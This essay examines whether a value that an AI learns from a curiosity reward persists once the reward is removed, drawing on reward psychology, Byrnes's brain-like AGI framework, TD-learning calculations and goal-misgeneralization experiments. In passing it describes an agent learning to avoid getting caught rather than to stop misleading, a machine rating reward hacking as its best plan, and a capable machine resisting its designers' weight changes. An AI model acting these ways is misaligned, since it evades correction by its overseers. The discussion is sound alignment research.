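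Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a similar experiment in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing. *Overjustification in a Token Economy* (Greene, Sternberg and Lepper, 1976) summarises the results. Some children agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate, some got the certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. Two weeks later, in their classrooms, the children who had drawn for the certificate spent significantly less time drawing than either of the other groups. The surprise certificate had no such effect, so drawing in order to get the certificate seems to have been the cause. Lepper and Greene's explanation, the *overjustification hypothesis*, is that the children saw themselves drawing for a prize and concluded that they didn't much like drawing.

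A single certificate is not much like a wage, so in 1976 Greene and colleagues tested a longer reward programme. For 13 school days, 44 children aged about nine to eleven could choose among four mathematical games. The experimenters then offered credit towards certificates and trophies. Children in three groups could earn it only by playing two of the games, while those in a control group could earn it with any of the four. Children in the three groups spent more time on the games that earned credit. When the credit stopped, two of the three groups spent significantly less time on those games than the control children did.

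Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron thought psychologists had made far too much of all this. *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996) points out that in Greene's experiment the decline appeared among children rewarded for their least favourite games and not among those rewarded for their favourites. This fits poorly with the overjustification hypothesis, which is about the loss of an existing interest. They also object that the control children had been getting rewards too. When Mynatt and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978 with an unrewarded control group, they found no harmful effect.

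Eisenberger and Cameron's main evidence is a 1994 analysis by Cameron and W. David Pierce that combined 96 experiments. Praise increased the time people later spent on a task by 0.38 standard deviations, and tangible rewards reduced it by 0.21. The reduction was statistically reliable only when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part. Rewards for finishing a task or doing it well had no reliable effect on later time, and no kind of reward reliably made people say they liked the task less. Eisenberger and Cameron suggest that some of the decline was temporary, since children who have just drawn many pictures may be tired of drawing, and people who have just lost a reward may be annoyed.

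They were right that the effect is narrower than popular books made it sound, but their finding of "no reliable effect" was weak. It came from only eight experiments on rewards for finishing and eight on rewards for doing well, and the average effect in both sets was slightly negative. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a larger analysis of 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards reduced later interest in all three situations, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Both sides agreed that praise doesn't reduce interest. Boredom straight after the task can't explain the nursery-school result, because Lepper's team waited two weeks before measuring the children's interest.

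These experiments suggest that ends shouldn't be treated as fixed. The puzzles and drawing materials were no less rewarding in themselves after the external rewards than before, but people's interest in them fell anyway. A learned value can apparently weaken while its original reward continues, at least in creatures that draw conclusions about themselves from what they are rewarded for. The results also make prizes seem less of a threat to a scientist's curiosity, since prizes usually reward good work and come with a lot of praise.

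Eisenberger has also studied how reward can turn a means into something more like an end. Effort is normally unpleasant. According to his theory of *learned industriousness*, if an animal or a person is regularly rewarded for working hard, the feeling of effort becomes a conditioned reinforcer and so becomes less unpleasant. Rats that had to press a lever hard for food later made more trips along a runway for occasional food than other rats did. Children with learning difficulties who earned rewards for reading accurately went on to draw and write more accurately, while those rewarded for reading fast wrote their stories faster. Years of doctoral training might do the same for hard thinking, and leave a scientist who likes difficulty wherever she finds it. But the rats still got food at the end of the runway, so they may only have learned that hard work gets rewarded. Only a devaluation test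 could show whether they had come to like effort itself.

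## How a curiosity reward shapes a learned value function

After designers switch off a machine's curiosity reward, the machine's behavior depends on what the reward has already changed inside it and whether anything reverses those changes. Byrnes describes the learning process in enough detail to work through these effects with numbers, at least for the brain-like machines he has in mind.

Byrnes starts from the claim that nobody can want a thing they have no concept of. People can like football because football is a concept in their model of the world. They might be delighted by some pattern of sights and sounds they have never encountered, but they can't yet like it or plan to get it. Innate rewards are therefore not goals, as he stresses in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. The innate pain circuit emits a negative signal when certain nerves fire. The goal of avoiding pain is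 learned later and consists of concepts.

By the same reasoning, a curiosity reward signals that something surprising has happened, but it doesn't give a machine the goal of finding things out. The machine's goals depend on which concepts the value can attach to, and Byrnes notes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* that there are none at the start of training. The earliest rewards can attach only to crude regularities, perhaps flicker or movement. "Understanding the world" is a sophisticated concept, and a machine might receive curiosity rewards for a long time before it learns it.

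### Which thought gets the credit

Byrnes illustrates credit assignment with his first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Beforehand he would have said it was going to be good, but his value function had little experience to draw on and predicted something mild. When he bit into it, innate taste circuits signalled that it was much better than predicted. The error changed his value function, and from then on he found the thought of eating prinsesstårta attractive enough to drop hints before his birthday.

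Credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives, so timing matters. If someone punches you in the back while you are thinking about a television programme, your attention turns to the pain before your brain assigns the credit, so you don't come to dread the programme. The brain's wiring also seems to limit which concepts can receive which kind of credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound.

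Discovery is a harder case than cake because a machine may have several things in mind when it discovers something. Suppose it notices that adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). It may be thinking about odd numbers, number theory and the activity of finding patterns when the curiosity reward arrives, and any of these could gain value.

Byrnes suggests, as a simple model, that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. We can use this model to calculate how credit divides between them. Suppose a machine studies primes, π and knots in turn, and every discovery brings a reward of 1. Each thought has two parts, the subject and "finding patterns", and each reward changes both parts equally. Because "finding patterns" is active every time, it ends up with a value of 0.75, and each subject with 0.25. A machine that studied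 only π would give 0.5 to each part, while one that studied ten subjects would give about 0.91 to finding patterns and 0.09 to each subject. The broadly trained machine would therefore place a high value on finding patterns in a new subject from the start, while the specialist would place more of its value on π itself.

The order in which a machine learns predictors also matters. Once the value function predicts a reward correctly, there is no error left to assign more credit, so the first adequate predictor tends to keep its credit. Byrnes connects this with blocking, the effect that Burke and colleagues used when they trained rats with flavoured pellets. If a machine has already learned that studying π brings surprises and only later forms the concept "mathematics", further study of π does not increase the value it assigns to mathematics, although that concept would have predicted the surprises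 just as well.

A better predictor can still displace the first one. When knots also turn out to be surprising, "π" can't predict the reward they bring, so the prediction error returns and "mathematics" begins to gain credit. Narrow attachments are therefore most likely in a machine whose experience has never required it to generalise. Designers who hope their machine will come to love useful research should worry about what it studies first, because if puzzles already predict the curiosity reward, "useful research" will gain little credit from it.

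### The update rule

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, is a standard method for turning rewards into a value function, and Byrnes thinks that brains use something related to it. After each experience, the learner makes this change:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the current value of a thought or situation, r is the reward received, and V′ is the value of whatever comes next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience can move V, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than V predicted.

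Suppose a machine starts with no interest in number theory. Each visit to the subject brings a curiosity reward of 1, and nothing of value follows, so V′ is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit raises V from 0 to 0.1. On the second visit the error is 0.9, so V rises to 0.19. The steps keep shrinking, and after 20 visits V is about 0.88.

The V′ term lets a means gain value without any reward of its own. In 2017, MIT Technology Review described an agent that played a version of *Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It learned to avoid getting killed because dying made it less able to explore. The further surprises that followed from staying alive were enough to give survival value.

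If the curiosity reward had been 0 from the start, the machine would have learned to value nothing. Byrnes makes this point in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* about MuZero, a game-playing program that would behave randomly forever if its reward function always returned 0. Cutting the reward after 20 visits is different, because V is already 0.88 by then. How V changes after the cut depends on the arrangement.

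| After the designers cut the curiosity reward | Value of number theory |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps learning and gets a reward of 0 on each visit | about 0.11 after 20 more visits |
| The designers freeze learning, or the machine never returns to the subject | stays at 0.88 |
| A different reward of 0.3 now follows each visit | about 0.37 after 20 more visits |
| Curiosity has its own value function, and the designers set its weight to 0 | 0 at once |

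When learning continues, the value halves about every seven visits. This is McClelland's slow extinction in its simplest form. The speed depends on the learning rate. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, a value of 0.88 would still be about 0.72 after 20 unrewarded visits. But a machine with that learning rate would also have needed more than 200 rewarded visits to reach 0.88, because the rule uses the same rate for gains and losses.

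The value of number theory fades with each unrewarded visit rather than with time, and a machine that chooses its own activities may stop visiting early. If its next-best activity has a value of 0.5, it will switch to that after six unrewarded visits, when the value of number theory has dropped to 0.47. The value then stays at 0.47 because no further visits lower it. The machine would appear to have lost interest in number theory until the other activity became less attractive.

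Losing interest in one subject also needn't mean losing interest in the others. The earlier machine valued finding patterns at 0.75 and each of its three subjects at 0.25. If it studies only π, without reward, until π no longer attracts it, the values of "π" and "finding patterns" fall by the same amount, and primes and knots keep half their original attraction. Designers who tested the machine only on π might wrongly conclude that it had lost its curiosity.

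Telling the machine that the reward is off won't speed this up much. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would produce very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved because credit assignment responds strongly to experience and barely at all to hearsay. A machine could likewise know that number theory no longer brings any reward and still find it attractive, much as Burke's rats kept working for their cue. Animals don't always need the experience, though. Byrnes opens *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* with two rat experiments that seem to contradict each other on how a change in a reward's worth affects behaviour.

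With a second reward, the machine's attachment to number theory outlasts the curiosity that created it, so the machine is easy to mistake for a true miser. After 20 visits, number theory has a value of 0.37, more than three times what it would have with no reward at all, and that value will settle at 0.3 and stay there. But, as with Allport's sailor, the attachment lasts because the second reward sustains it. If the machine's supervisors praise it for clever proofs, they may be supplying that reward themselves.

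The value of a means can fall more slowly than the value of what it leads to. Suppose that running supercomputers leads to digits of π, which bring the curiosity reward. Both have reached a value of 1, with no discount for delay. After the designers cut the reward, 20 more visits lower the value of the digits to 0.12 but the value of the computers only to 0.39. The computers' value falls later because it follows the value of the digits. Rescorla found something similar when he devalued the food at the end of a chain of cues.

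This lag would be smaller in the learner Byrnes describes. When he walks upstairs to fetch a sweater, he keeps the idea of putting it on in mind the whole way, so his brain can credit that idea for the warmth in a single step. A machine that keeps "computers for digits" in mind throughout the project could lose interest in the computers and the digits at the same time.

### Subjects that run out of surprises

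The example so far keeps the curiosity reward at 1 on every visit, but real subjects become familiar. If each visit to a subject is 20 per cent less surprising than the one before, its value peaks at about 0.27 on the sixth visit and falls to 0.11 by the twentieth, even though the designers haven't switched the reward off. Only a subject that keeps yielding surprises can build up a value high enough to be dangerous if it remains after the reward is switched off.

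Which subjects a machine learns to value from a curiosity reward depends on how the designers define surprise. If the reward is for anything the machine fails to predict, white noise will produce reward forever, and so will the digits of π if the machine hasn't learned to calculate them. If the reward is for getting better at predicting, noise soon stops producing reward because no machine can get better at predicting it. Designers do try to avoid rewarding noise. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* (2026) describes a curiosity reward that uses a mismatch signal, so that the simulated fish explores its surroundings and doesn't simply look for new stimuli or white noise.

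Mathematics and most sciences would keep earning reward under either definition of curiosity, because they always contain something the machine can't yet predict but could learn to. A better definition therefore removes the most pointless fixations but leaves fixations on respectable subjects, and these may be stronger.

### When nothing corrects the guess

The table assumes that a missing reward counts as a reward of 0. Textbook TD learning does the same, but Byrnes doubts that brains do. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes an alternative, using digestion as an example. When a learned predictor signals that food is on its way, the body starts making digestive enzymes. If the innate circuits have no information either way, they use the predictor's output, which also becomes the "right answer" that the predictor learns from. The error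 is then zero, so the predictor doesn't change.

Byrnes calls this *defer-to-predictor mode*. In the opposite, *override mode*, innate circuits use their own evidence to correct the predictor. For example, they might detect food in the mouth, or that the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come.

He thinks valence works in roughly the same way. When an innate reward provides a signal, it corrects the value function; otherwise the current guess stands. A designer can therefore switch off a curiosity reward in two ways that look almost alike in the code. If the reward function returns 0, each visit to number theory is evidence that number theory is worthless. If it returns nothing, the visit provides no evidence, and the value can stay at 0.88 even with learning switched on.

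Byrnes expects the truth about brains to lie somewhere between these two versions, closer to the second. His modest evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, though it should if the brain added up its rewards. He also says that the choice between the two versions doesn't matter much for the big picture, but it matters a great deal for whether a learned value outlasts its reward. Even a compromise that gives the innate signal of 0 a tenth of the weight and the existing guess the rest would leave the value of number theory at about 0.72 after 20 visits instead of 0.11.

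Deferring doesn't protect a value completely. When the machine moves from one thought to another, the value of the earlier thought shifts towards the value of the later one. If the machine always ends a session of number theory by filling in a log, and the log has a value of 0.2, the value of number theory will fall to about 0.28 after 20 sessions. But if one mathematical thought leads to another that is just as attractive, their values sustain each other and neither falls.

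Phobias may be a human example of the same thing. The writer Scott Alexander uses the term *trapped priors* for beliefs that experience fails to correct because they shape the experience itself. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* attributes trapped priors to defer-to-predictor mode. If the mere idea of a spider makes someone's heart race, no innate circuit will signal that garden spiders are harmless, and the fear may be just as strong after thousands of encounters.

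An override can end it, though. The therapist David Burns was afraid of heights as a schoolboy until a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared and never returned. Byrnes thinks Burns's brainstem eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that this corrected the predictor. He calls this explanation "speculation piled on top of speculation". If he is right, a machine could have a similar rule for boredom that would output a 0 after a long stretch of unrewarded study, but its designers would have to think of including it.

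It is less clear that an interest can sustain itself as a fear does. A racing heart is unpleasant, so for someone who fears spiders, every encounter with one really does go badly. An interest could work this way only if feeling interested counted as a reward. Byrnes says that someone who keeps fondly recalling a massage will gradually find the memory less motivating, because the learning continues while no massage arrives.

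Abstract thought is nevertheless where deference should be most common. The brainstem can check whether someone drinking water is thirsty and has a wet tongue, but Byrnes notes that when someone works through a math problem mentally, it has almost no independent information about how the work is going, apart from whatever curiosity and social rewards provide. A machine without social rewards that has just lost its curiosity reward would have nothing to check its mathematical thoughts against. Innate signals are therefore least likely to correct the goals that curiosity is most likely to create, which are those in subjects where there is always more to learn.

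### Too much updating or too little

In a 2025 essay on over- and under-sculpting, Byrnes explains why designers might not want the obvious remedy, which is to keep the machine updating and count missing rewards as 0. *Sculpting* is his term for the process by which rewards reshape an agent's desires. The longer it runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, a machine whose desires fit it perfectly might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. Likewise, a perfect fit to a badly defined curiosity reward might lead a machine to spend its time generating noise to look at.

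The remedy for over-sculpting is to stop updating the machine's desires at some point. The machine must still learn facts, but its designers could set the learning rate for values to zero, so that it keeps the desires it has at that moment. If they do this soon after cutting the curiosity reward, the value it places on number theory stays at 0.88, so the precaution against over-sculpting preserves a different kind of misaligned goal.

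Waiting for the leftovers to fade before freezing anything would help, but the remaining rewards, flaws included, would keep shaping the machine during the wait. Byrnes thinks freezing everything at a set time is too crude in any case, because the machine may learn the wrong desire first. A machine that gets a negative reward when people catch it misleading them will probably learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", so there may be no early moment at which its desires are right.

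Freezing early goals has two further drawbacks. The first, which Byrnes considers minor, is that the result is hard to predict because it depends on what the machine happened to learn first. The second is that concepts shift as a machine learns more, and a frozen desire shifts with them. Suppose the designers freeze a strong desire for "discovery" in a machine that later becomes able to edit its own memory. If it deletes a theorem and proves it again, it is unclear whether that counts as discovery. Nobody settled this when the desire formed, and a reward that might have settled it no longer has any influence.

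Predicting rewards perfectly isn't a sensible target for the value function. Byrnes argues that if it did so, it would rate hacking the machine's reward signal as the best available plan. If its predictions are less than perfect, the machine's values differ from its rewards by definition. He proposes judging each update by whether it moves the machine towards what its designers intended. By that standard, the designers should allow the update that lowered the value of number theory from 0.88 to 0.11 and block any that makes noise more attractive.

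Selective updating of this kind seems possible, since Byrnes thinks people do it. In his account, the brain learns while other people are physically present what compassion should respond to, and mostly stops revising that when they are absent. This would explain why we don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though we could often get away with it. To do the same for curiosity, designers would have to know which of a machine's values came from it.

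### A separate value function for each drive

One way to tell which reward a value comes from is to learn a separate value function for each innate reward, as Byrnes proposes. One function predicts the curiosity reward, another predicts the reward for solar cells, and so on. A formula that the programmers can read, perhaps a weighted average, combines these predictions into an overall valence.

Suppose that number theory has a value of 0.88 in the curiosity function and 0.05 in the solar-cell function, because a little of it helps with the calculations. If the designers set the weight on curiosity to 0, the machine's interest in number theory falls at once to the level that the 0.05 supports, without any relearning. Its habit of looking up research on materials survives, because it learned from working on solar cells that this helps. Byrnes's solar-cell machine, which seeks information only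 because it is useful, is much more plausible with this design.

Similarly, people who feel sick are repelled by the thought of eating cake, and even of ordering one for next week, although they know they will be well by then. Tiredness or anger can briefly make a lifelong ambition unappealing. An ordinary agent trained on Atari games has no equivalent, and its behaviour changes only gradually after someone changes its reward function.

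The separate value functions also let the designers monitor why a plan appeals to the machine. A plan might appeal to it because the plan helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, and so on through ten more steps to an innate reward. Even if the designers didn't understand the plan, they could still see how much of its appeal came from curiosity.

This is the best answer to premise 4 in Byrnes's work, but it has gaps. It suppresses only the value stored in the curiosity function. If supervisors praised the machine's discoveries during training, number theory also has value in the approval function, and that value remains. The value in the curiosity function isn't erased either, and it returns in full if anyone restores the weight, as the appeal of cake returns when nausea passes. The designers also need to be able to change the weight, which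 a capable machine with goals of its own might try to prevent.

### The passage Byrnes withdrew

Until recently, Byrnes's series contained a passage that people could quote almost directly to show that a brain-like AGI would turn means into ends. In its heading, he wrote that instrumental preferences (wanting something as a means) and final preferences (wanting it as an end) seem to be mixed together. He argued that there is no deep distinction between the two in brain algorithms, because the computation for a high-valence thought looks the same however it came to have that valence.

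His example was his first smartphone. At first, he took it out of his pocket only because he wanted to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, credit assignment had given value to the movement itself, and he would find himself pulling out the phone without knowing why.

In January 2026 he deleted the passage, noting that he now thinks everything in it was "wrong, or confused, or redundant" with the rest of the post. He doesn't say which parts were which. If the passage was redundant, the argument loses only a convenient quotation. But if it was wrong, brains may treat means and ends differently after all, and a machine like them might drop its means as soon as they stopped being useful.

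The rest of his account suggests that the process survives, since it still includes credit assignment, the valence of concepts and self-confirming learned guesses. His chapter on the alignment problem, which he revised in the same month, still says that "things that lead to desirable consequences tend to become themselves desirable". But that sentence is about a machine that reasons from means to ends, so it may describe only the ordinary wanting of something as a means to an end.

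The smartphone example is weak support for premise 2. Someone who reaches for a phone without knowing why has a habit, and habit was one of the rival explanations. He probably wouldn't cross town just to handle the phone, as he might if handling it had become an end in itself.

The example still illustrates a distinction that doesn't depend on the deleted claim and is similar to the one between specific and general value in Burke's rats. On the first day, the thought "take out the phone and check Twitter" was attractive only because of its second half. If Twitter had shut down then, he would immediately have had no reason to reach for the phone. Months later, taking out the phone had a stored value of its own, which would have lasted after a shutdown until he unlearned it through experience.

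## Experiments with artificial agents that came to pursue a means

The number-theory calculations show how a machine could keep valuing something after its reward had stopped, but they don't show that real agents do this. The closest example so far of a machine treating a means as an end is a small video-game agent that collects keys it can't use.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes twice as many keys as chests.

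Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. The agent should pick up every key, because each one will open a chest. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and gained it nothing. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those, leaving chests unopened.

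Langosco and colleagues describe the goal the agent had learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They don't say how often it collected too many keys. They suggest it learned this goal partly because picking up keys went together with opening chests in training and gave more frequent signs of progress. They call the general problem *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

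The agent looks like a miser, since keys had mattered only for what they opened. This wasn't a devaluation test, because chests were worth as much in the test as in training. The agent had never trained in a maze with spare keys, so it couldn't have learned that they were useless. It may have valued keys for themselves, or it may have been following a rule that more keys mean more chests, which had always held in training. Hsee's students, who earned more chocolate than they could eat, could have made the same mistake. The agent's pursuit of the displayed keys looks more like sign-tracking, in which an animal approaches a cue for food instead of the food.

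It is also hard to tell which part of such an agent would hold a value. The agent has an *actor*, which picks its moves, and a *critic*, a value function that helps train the actor. In another of the team's games, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic gave high values to images of the end wall, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. But when the team let the agent pass through the wall, in all 114 cases it ran past the spot the critic rated highest. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals, so designers who inspected only the value function would have misjudged what the agent would do.

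### Correcting the mistake

In the coin game, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent's pursuit of keys was harder to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys and chests game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With standard training, the agent kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels had more keys than chests.

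They also proved that a small share of levels with spare keys may not be enough to prevent the wrong goal. Suppose the most an agent can score on a level is 1, and only 1 per cent of levels have spare keys. An agent that scores nothing on those levels loses at most 0.01 from its average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent can still have the wrong goal.

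Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An agent that hoards keys has high regret on levels with spare keys, so it trains on more of those levels. This generally helped. But in the keys game, one such method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts. Agents rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much they could improve. When the team gave it the true best score, the method corrected the hoarding even when levels with spare keys were very rare.

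These agents could therefore unlearn hoarding if it left them worse off often enough during training. This fits slow extinction better than it fits Allport's permanent motives. But designers have to know, or be able to find out, which situations would expose the mistake.

### Means and ends in language models

A language model can pursue a useless key without any training in the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on moving through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

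In another grid, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if neither the key nor anything else made it prefer one route. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it resembles the children who worked for discs after seeing other children receive them more than it resembles the miser, who learned the use of money by spending it.

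*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested more directly whether models value things for what they lead to. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, one start might give a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other only 20 per cent. If a model values the starts only as means, its preferences between them should follow from how much it values the endings. More capable models fit this pattern better, which counts against the idea that models generally confuse means with ends. But the scenarios were imaginary, and no model had been rewarded for reaching any of the starts.

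Designers can also give an agent a reward that treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that learns what Alice wants from her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables or may eat them for her health. The paper constructs an example in which treating a means as an end, even slightly, leads to very bad outcomes. This happens only in certain environments, but the example is a reason not to assume that a weak leftover interest in number theory would be harmless.

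### How programmers build curiosity

The work on keys and chests was not about curiosity. To make an agent curious, programmers usually add a bonus to its task reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write the total reward as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the curiosity bonus, and β is the weight given to the bonus.

The simplest bonus is for *prediction error*, the size of the agent's mistake when it predicts what it will observe next. Another kind rewards novelty. In a small world the program can count visits to each place, but camera images almost never repeat exactly, so programmers need a substitute for counting. *Random network distillation*, one such substitute, uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output on the images the agent sees. The second network does this well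 for familiar images and poorly for new ones, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent for finding situations where their predictions differ.

A *learning progress* bonus rewards improvement in prediction. Hou and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the current error from the logarithm of the error expected before the latest round of learning. The bonus is about 0.69 if the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and 0 if it stays at 0.8.

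These bonuses can determine whether an agent learns at all. In one condition of *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents faced penalties and got a reward only at the goal. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while those with one reached it within the first few thousand. However, training collapsed when the researchers raised the bonus's weight from 0.03 to 0.1.

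### The screen of random noise

An agent given a bonus for prediction error can keep getting it from white noise forever. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an agent that gets stuck watching static on a television. The problem is worst when the agent can control the television with a remote.

Hou and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a small car. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited during training. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

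| What earned the bonus | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 91% | 13% |
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 46% | 28% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91% | 61% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The prediction-error method in the table is designed to ignore anything the agent can't influence, but that probably helped little here because the agent itself switched the noise on. Learning progress did best with noise, but without noise it did worse than two of the other methods. It is also not obvious how to measure progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's error can stay level for a while when the model is still changing internally, and a bonus based on falling error would register no learning during that time.

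An agent that can look obsessed with a noisy screen is still receiving its exploration bonus, like Byrnes's π machine. The agents in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which seemed to "never stop exploring", were also still receiving a bonus. Some of them learned to play well from the bonus alone, but in that set-up it never faded completely. To find out whether such an agent had become attached to exploring, someone would have to stop the bonus.

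A curiosity bonus that has faded on its own can return, so fading is no substitute for removing the curiosity term from the reward function. When Hou and colleagues' agent played *Montezuma's Revenge*, its bonus dwindled as it ran out of new places, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps when it entered an unfamiliar area. The curiosity term was still in the reward function, and the bonus had dwindled only because the agent had run out of new places.

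### When an added reward is harmless

Designers have mostly worried about what a bonus does while it is active. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) notes that an agent maximising the sum of task reward and bonus may not maximise the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell had already worked out which added rewards avoid this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

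Suppose a designer gives a robot a point for every step towards its charger. The robot can step back and forth forever, collecting points without charging. To prevent this, stepping away has to cost as much as stepping closer earns. The designer gives every situation s a fixed number Φ(s), its *potential*, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on the future. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 far from the charger and 10 near it. Moving closer earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving away again costs 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later. The round trip earns exactly nothing.

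The same cancellation happens on any route. After n moves, the added rewards come to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. In the long run, every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original, may change the best plan unless the designer knows more about the environment.

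An ordinary curiosity bonus doesn't have this form, because it depends on what the agent already knows and so can't be calculated from a fixed number for each place. A room might earn a bonus of 1 on the first visit and almost nothing on the hundredth, and the agent doesn't lose the bonus when it leaves. A common fix is to reduce the bonus until the trouble stops, but according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), this doesn't generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same. The paper offers a way to convert curiosity bonuses into a form that does.

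This theorem helps less with premise 4 than it may seem to. Once the designers switch off a curiosity bonus, only the task reward remains, so the best policy is the same as if there had never been a bonus. But the agent may never learn that policy, because its values still reflect the old bonus.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving a potential-based reward makes the same updates as one that receives no added reward but starts with the potential built into its estimates of how good each action is. Even this harmless kind of reward therefore works like an initial preference that experience has to correct. If learning stops early, some of that preference may remain.

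### Curiosity bonuses in language models

Researchers now also use exploration bonuses to train language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen methods for encouraging exploration, including bonuses for answers that are uncertain, unfamiliar, or different in meaning from the rest. Some of these have little to do with curiosity in Byrnes's sense. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that a curious agent needs a model that predicts its environment and a reward for improving that model. The bonus in *CDE* (2025) instead rewards a model for sentences to which it assigns low probability, and is capped at a fraction of the task reward.

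In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs for open mathematical problems. A small additional network predicted changes in the language model's internal state, rather than in the outside world, with each word or word fragment the model produced. The model received a bonus based on the prediction error, but only when it chose something other than its most likely option. Averaged over three runs, models with the bonus did better than otherwise identical models without it on five of the six problems, by up to 18 per cent. On some tasks, though, models with the largest bonus tested did worse than models with none.

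Over 50 rounds of training, Feng and colleagues lowered the weight on the bonus, but never to zero. In the last 11 rounds, when the weight was near its lowest, their models still wrote more varied programs than models without a bonus (a diversity score of 411 against 331 on one problem). The remaining bonus could explain this variety, as could the archive of earlier programs from which each new attempt started, so the result doesn't show that a taste for novelty outlasted its reward. The score also compares only superficial features, such as program length and the characters used.

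Researchers disagree about whether an exploration bonus should fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that it should, because a lasting bonus can bias what the agent learns. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports that the bonus can shrink too early in agents that work with images and text. Its method includes a reset to prevent this, and agents without the reset did worse late in training. A shrinking bonus should have mattered less if the agents had already come to value exploration for its own sake, though task performance is a poor measure of what an agent values.

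### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to a reward-removal test. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of the agents again with a different object. To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 trials for each of 276 pairs.

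An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one trained only on red crosses. The pattern held across the 96 agents trained in two stages. In a larger set of 298 agents, a statistical model that used the whole training history correctly predicted the preferred object 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last stage.

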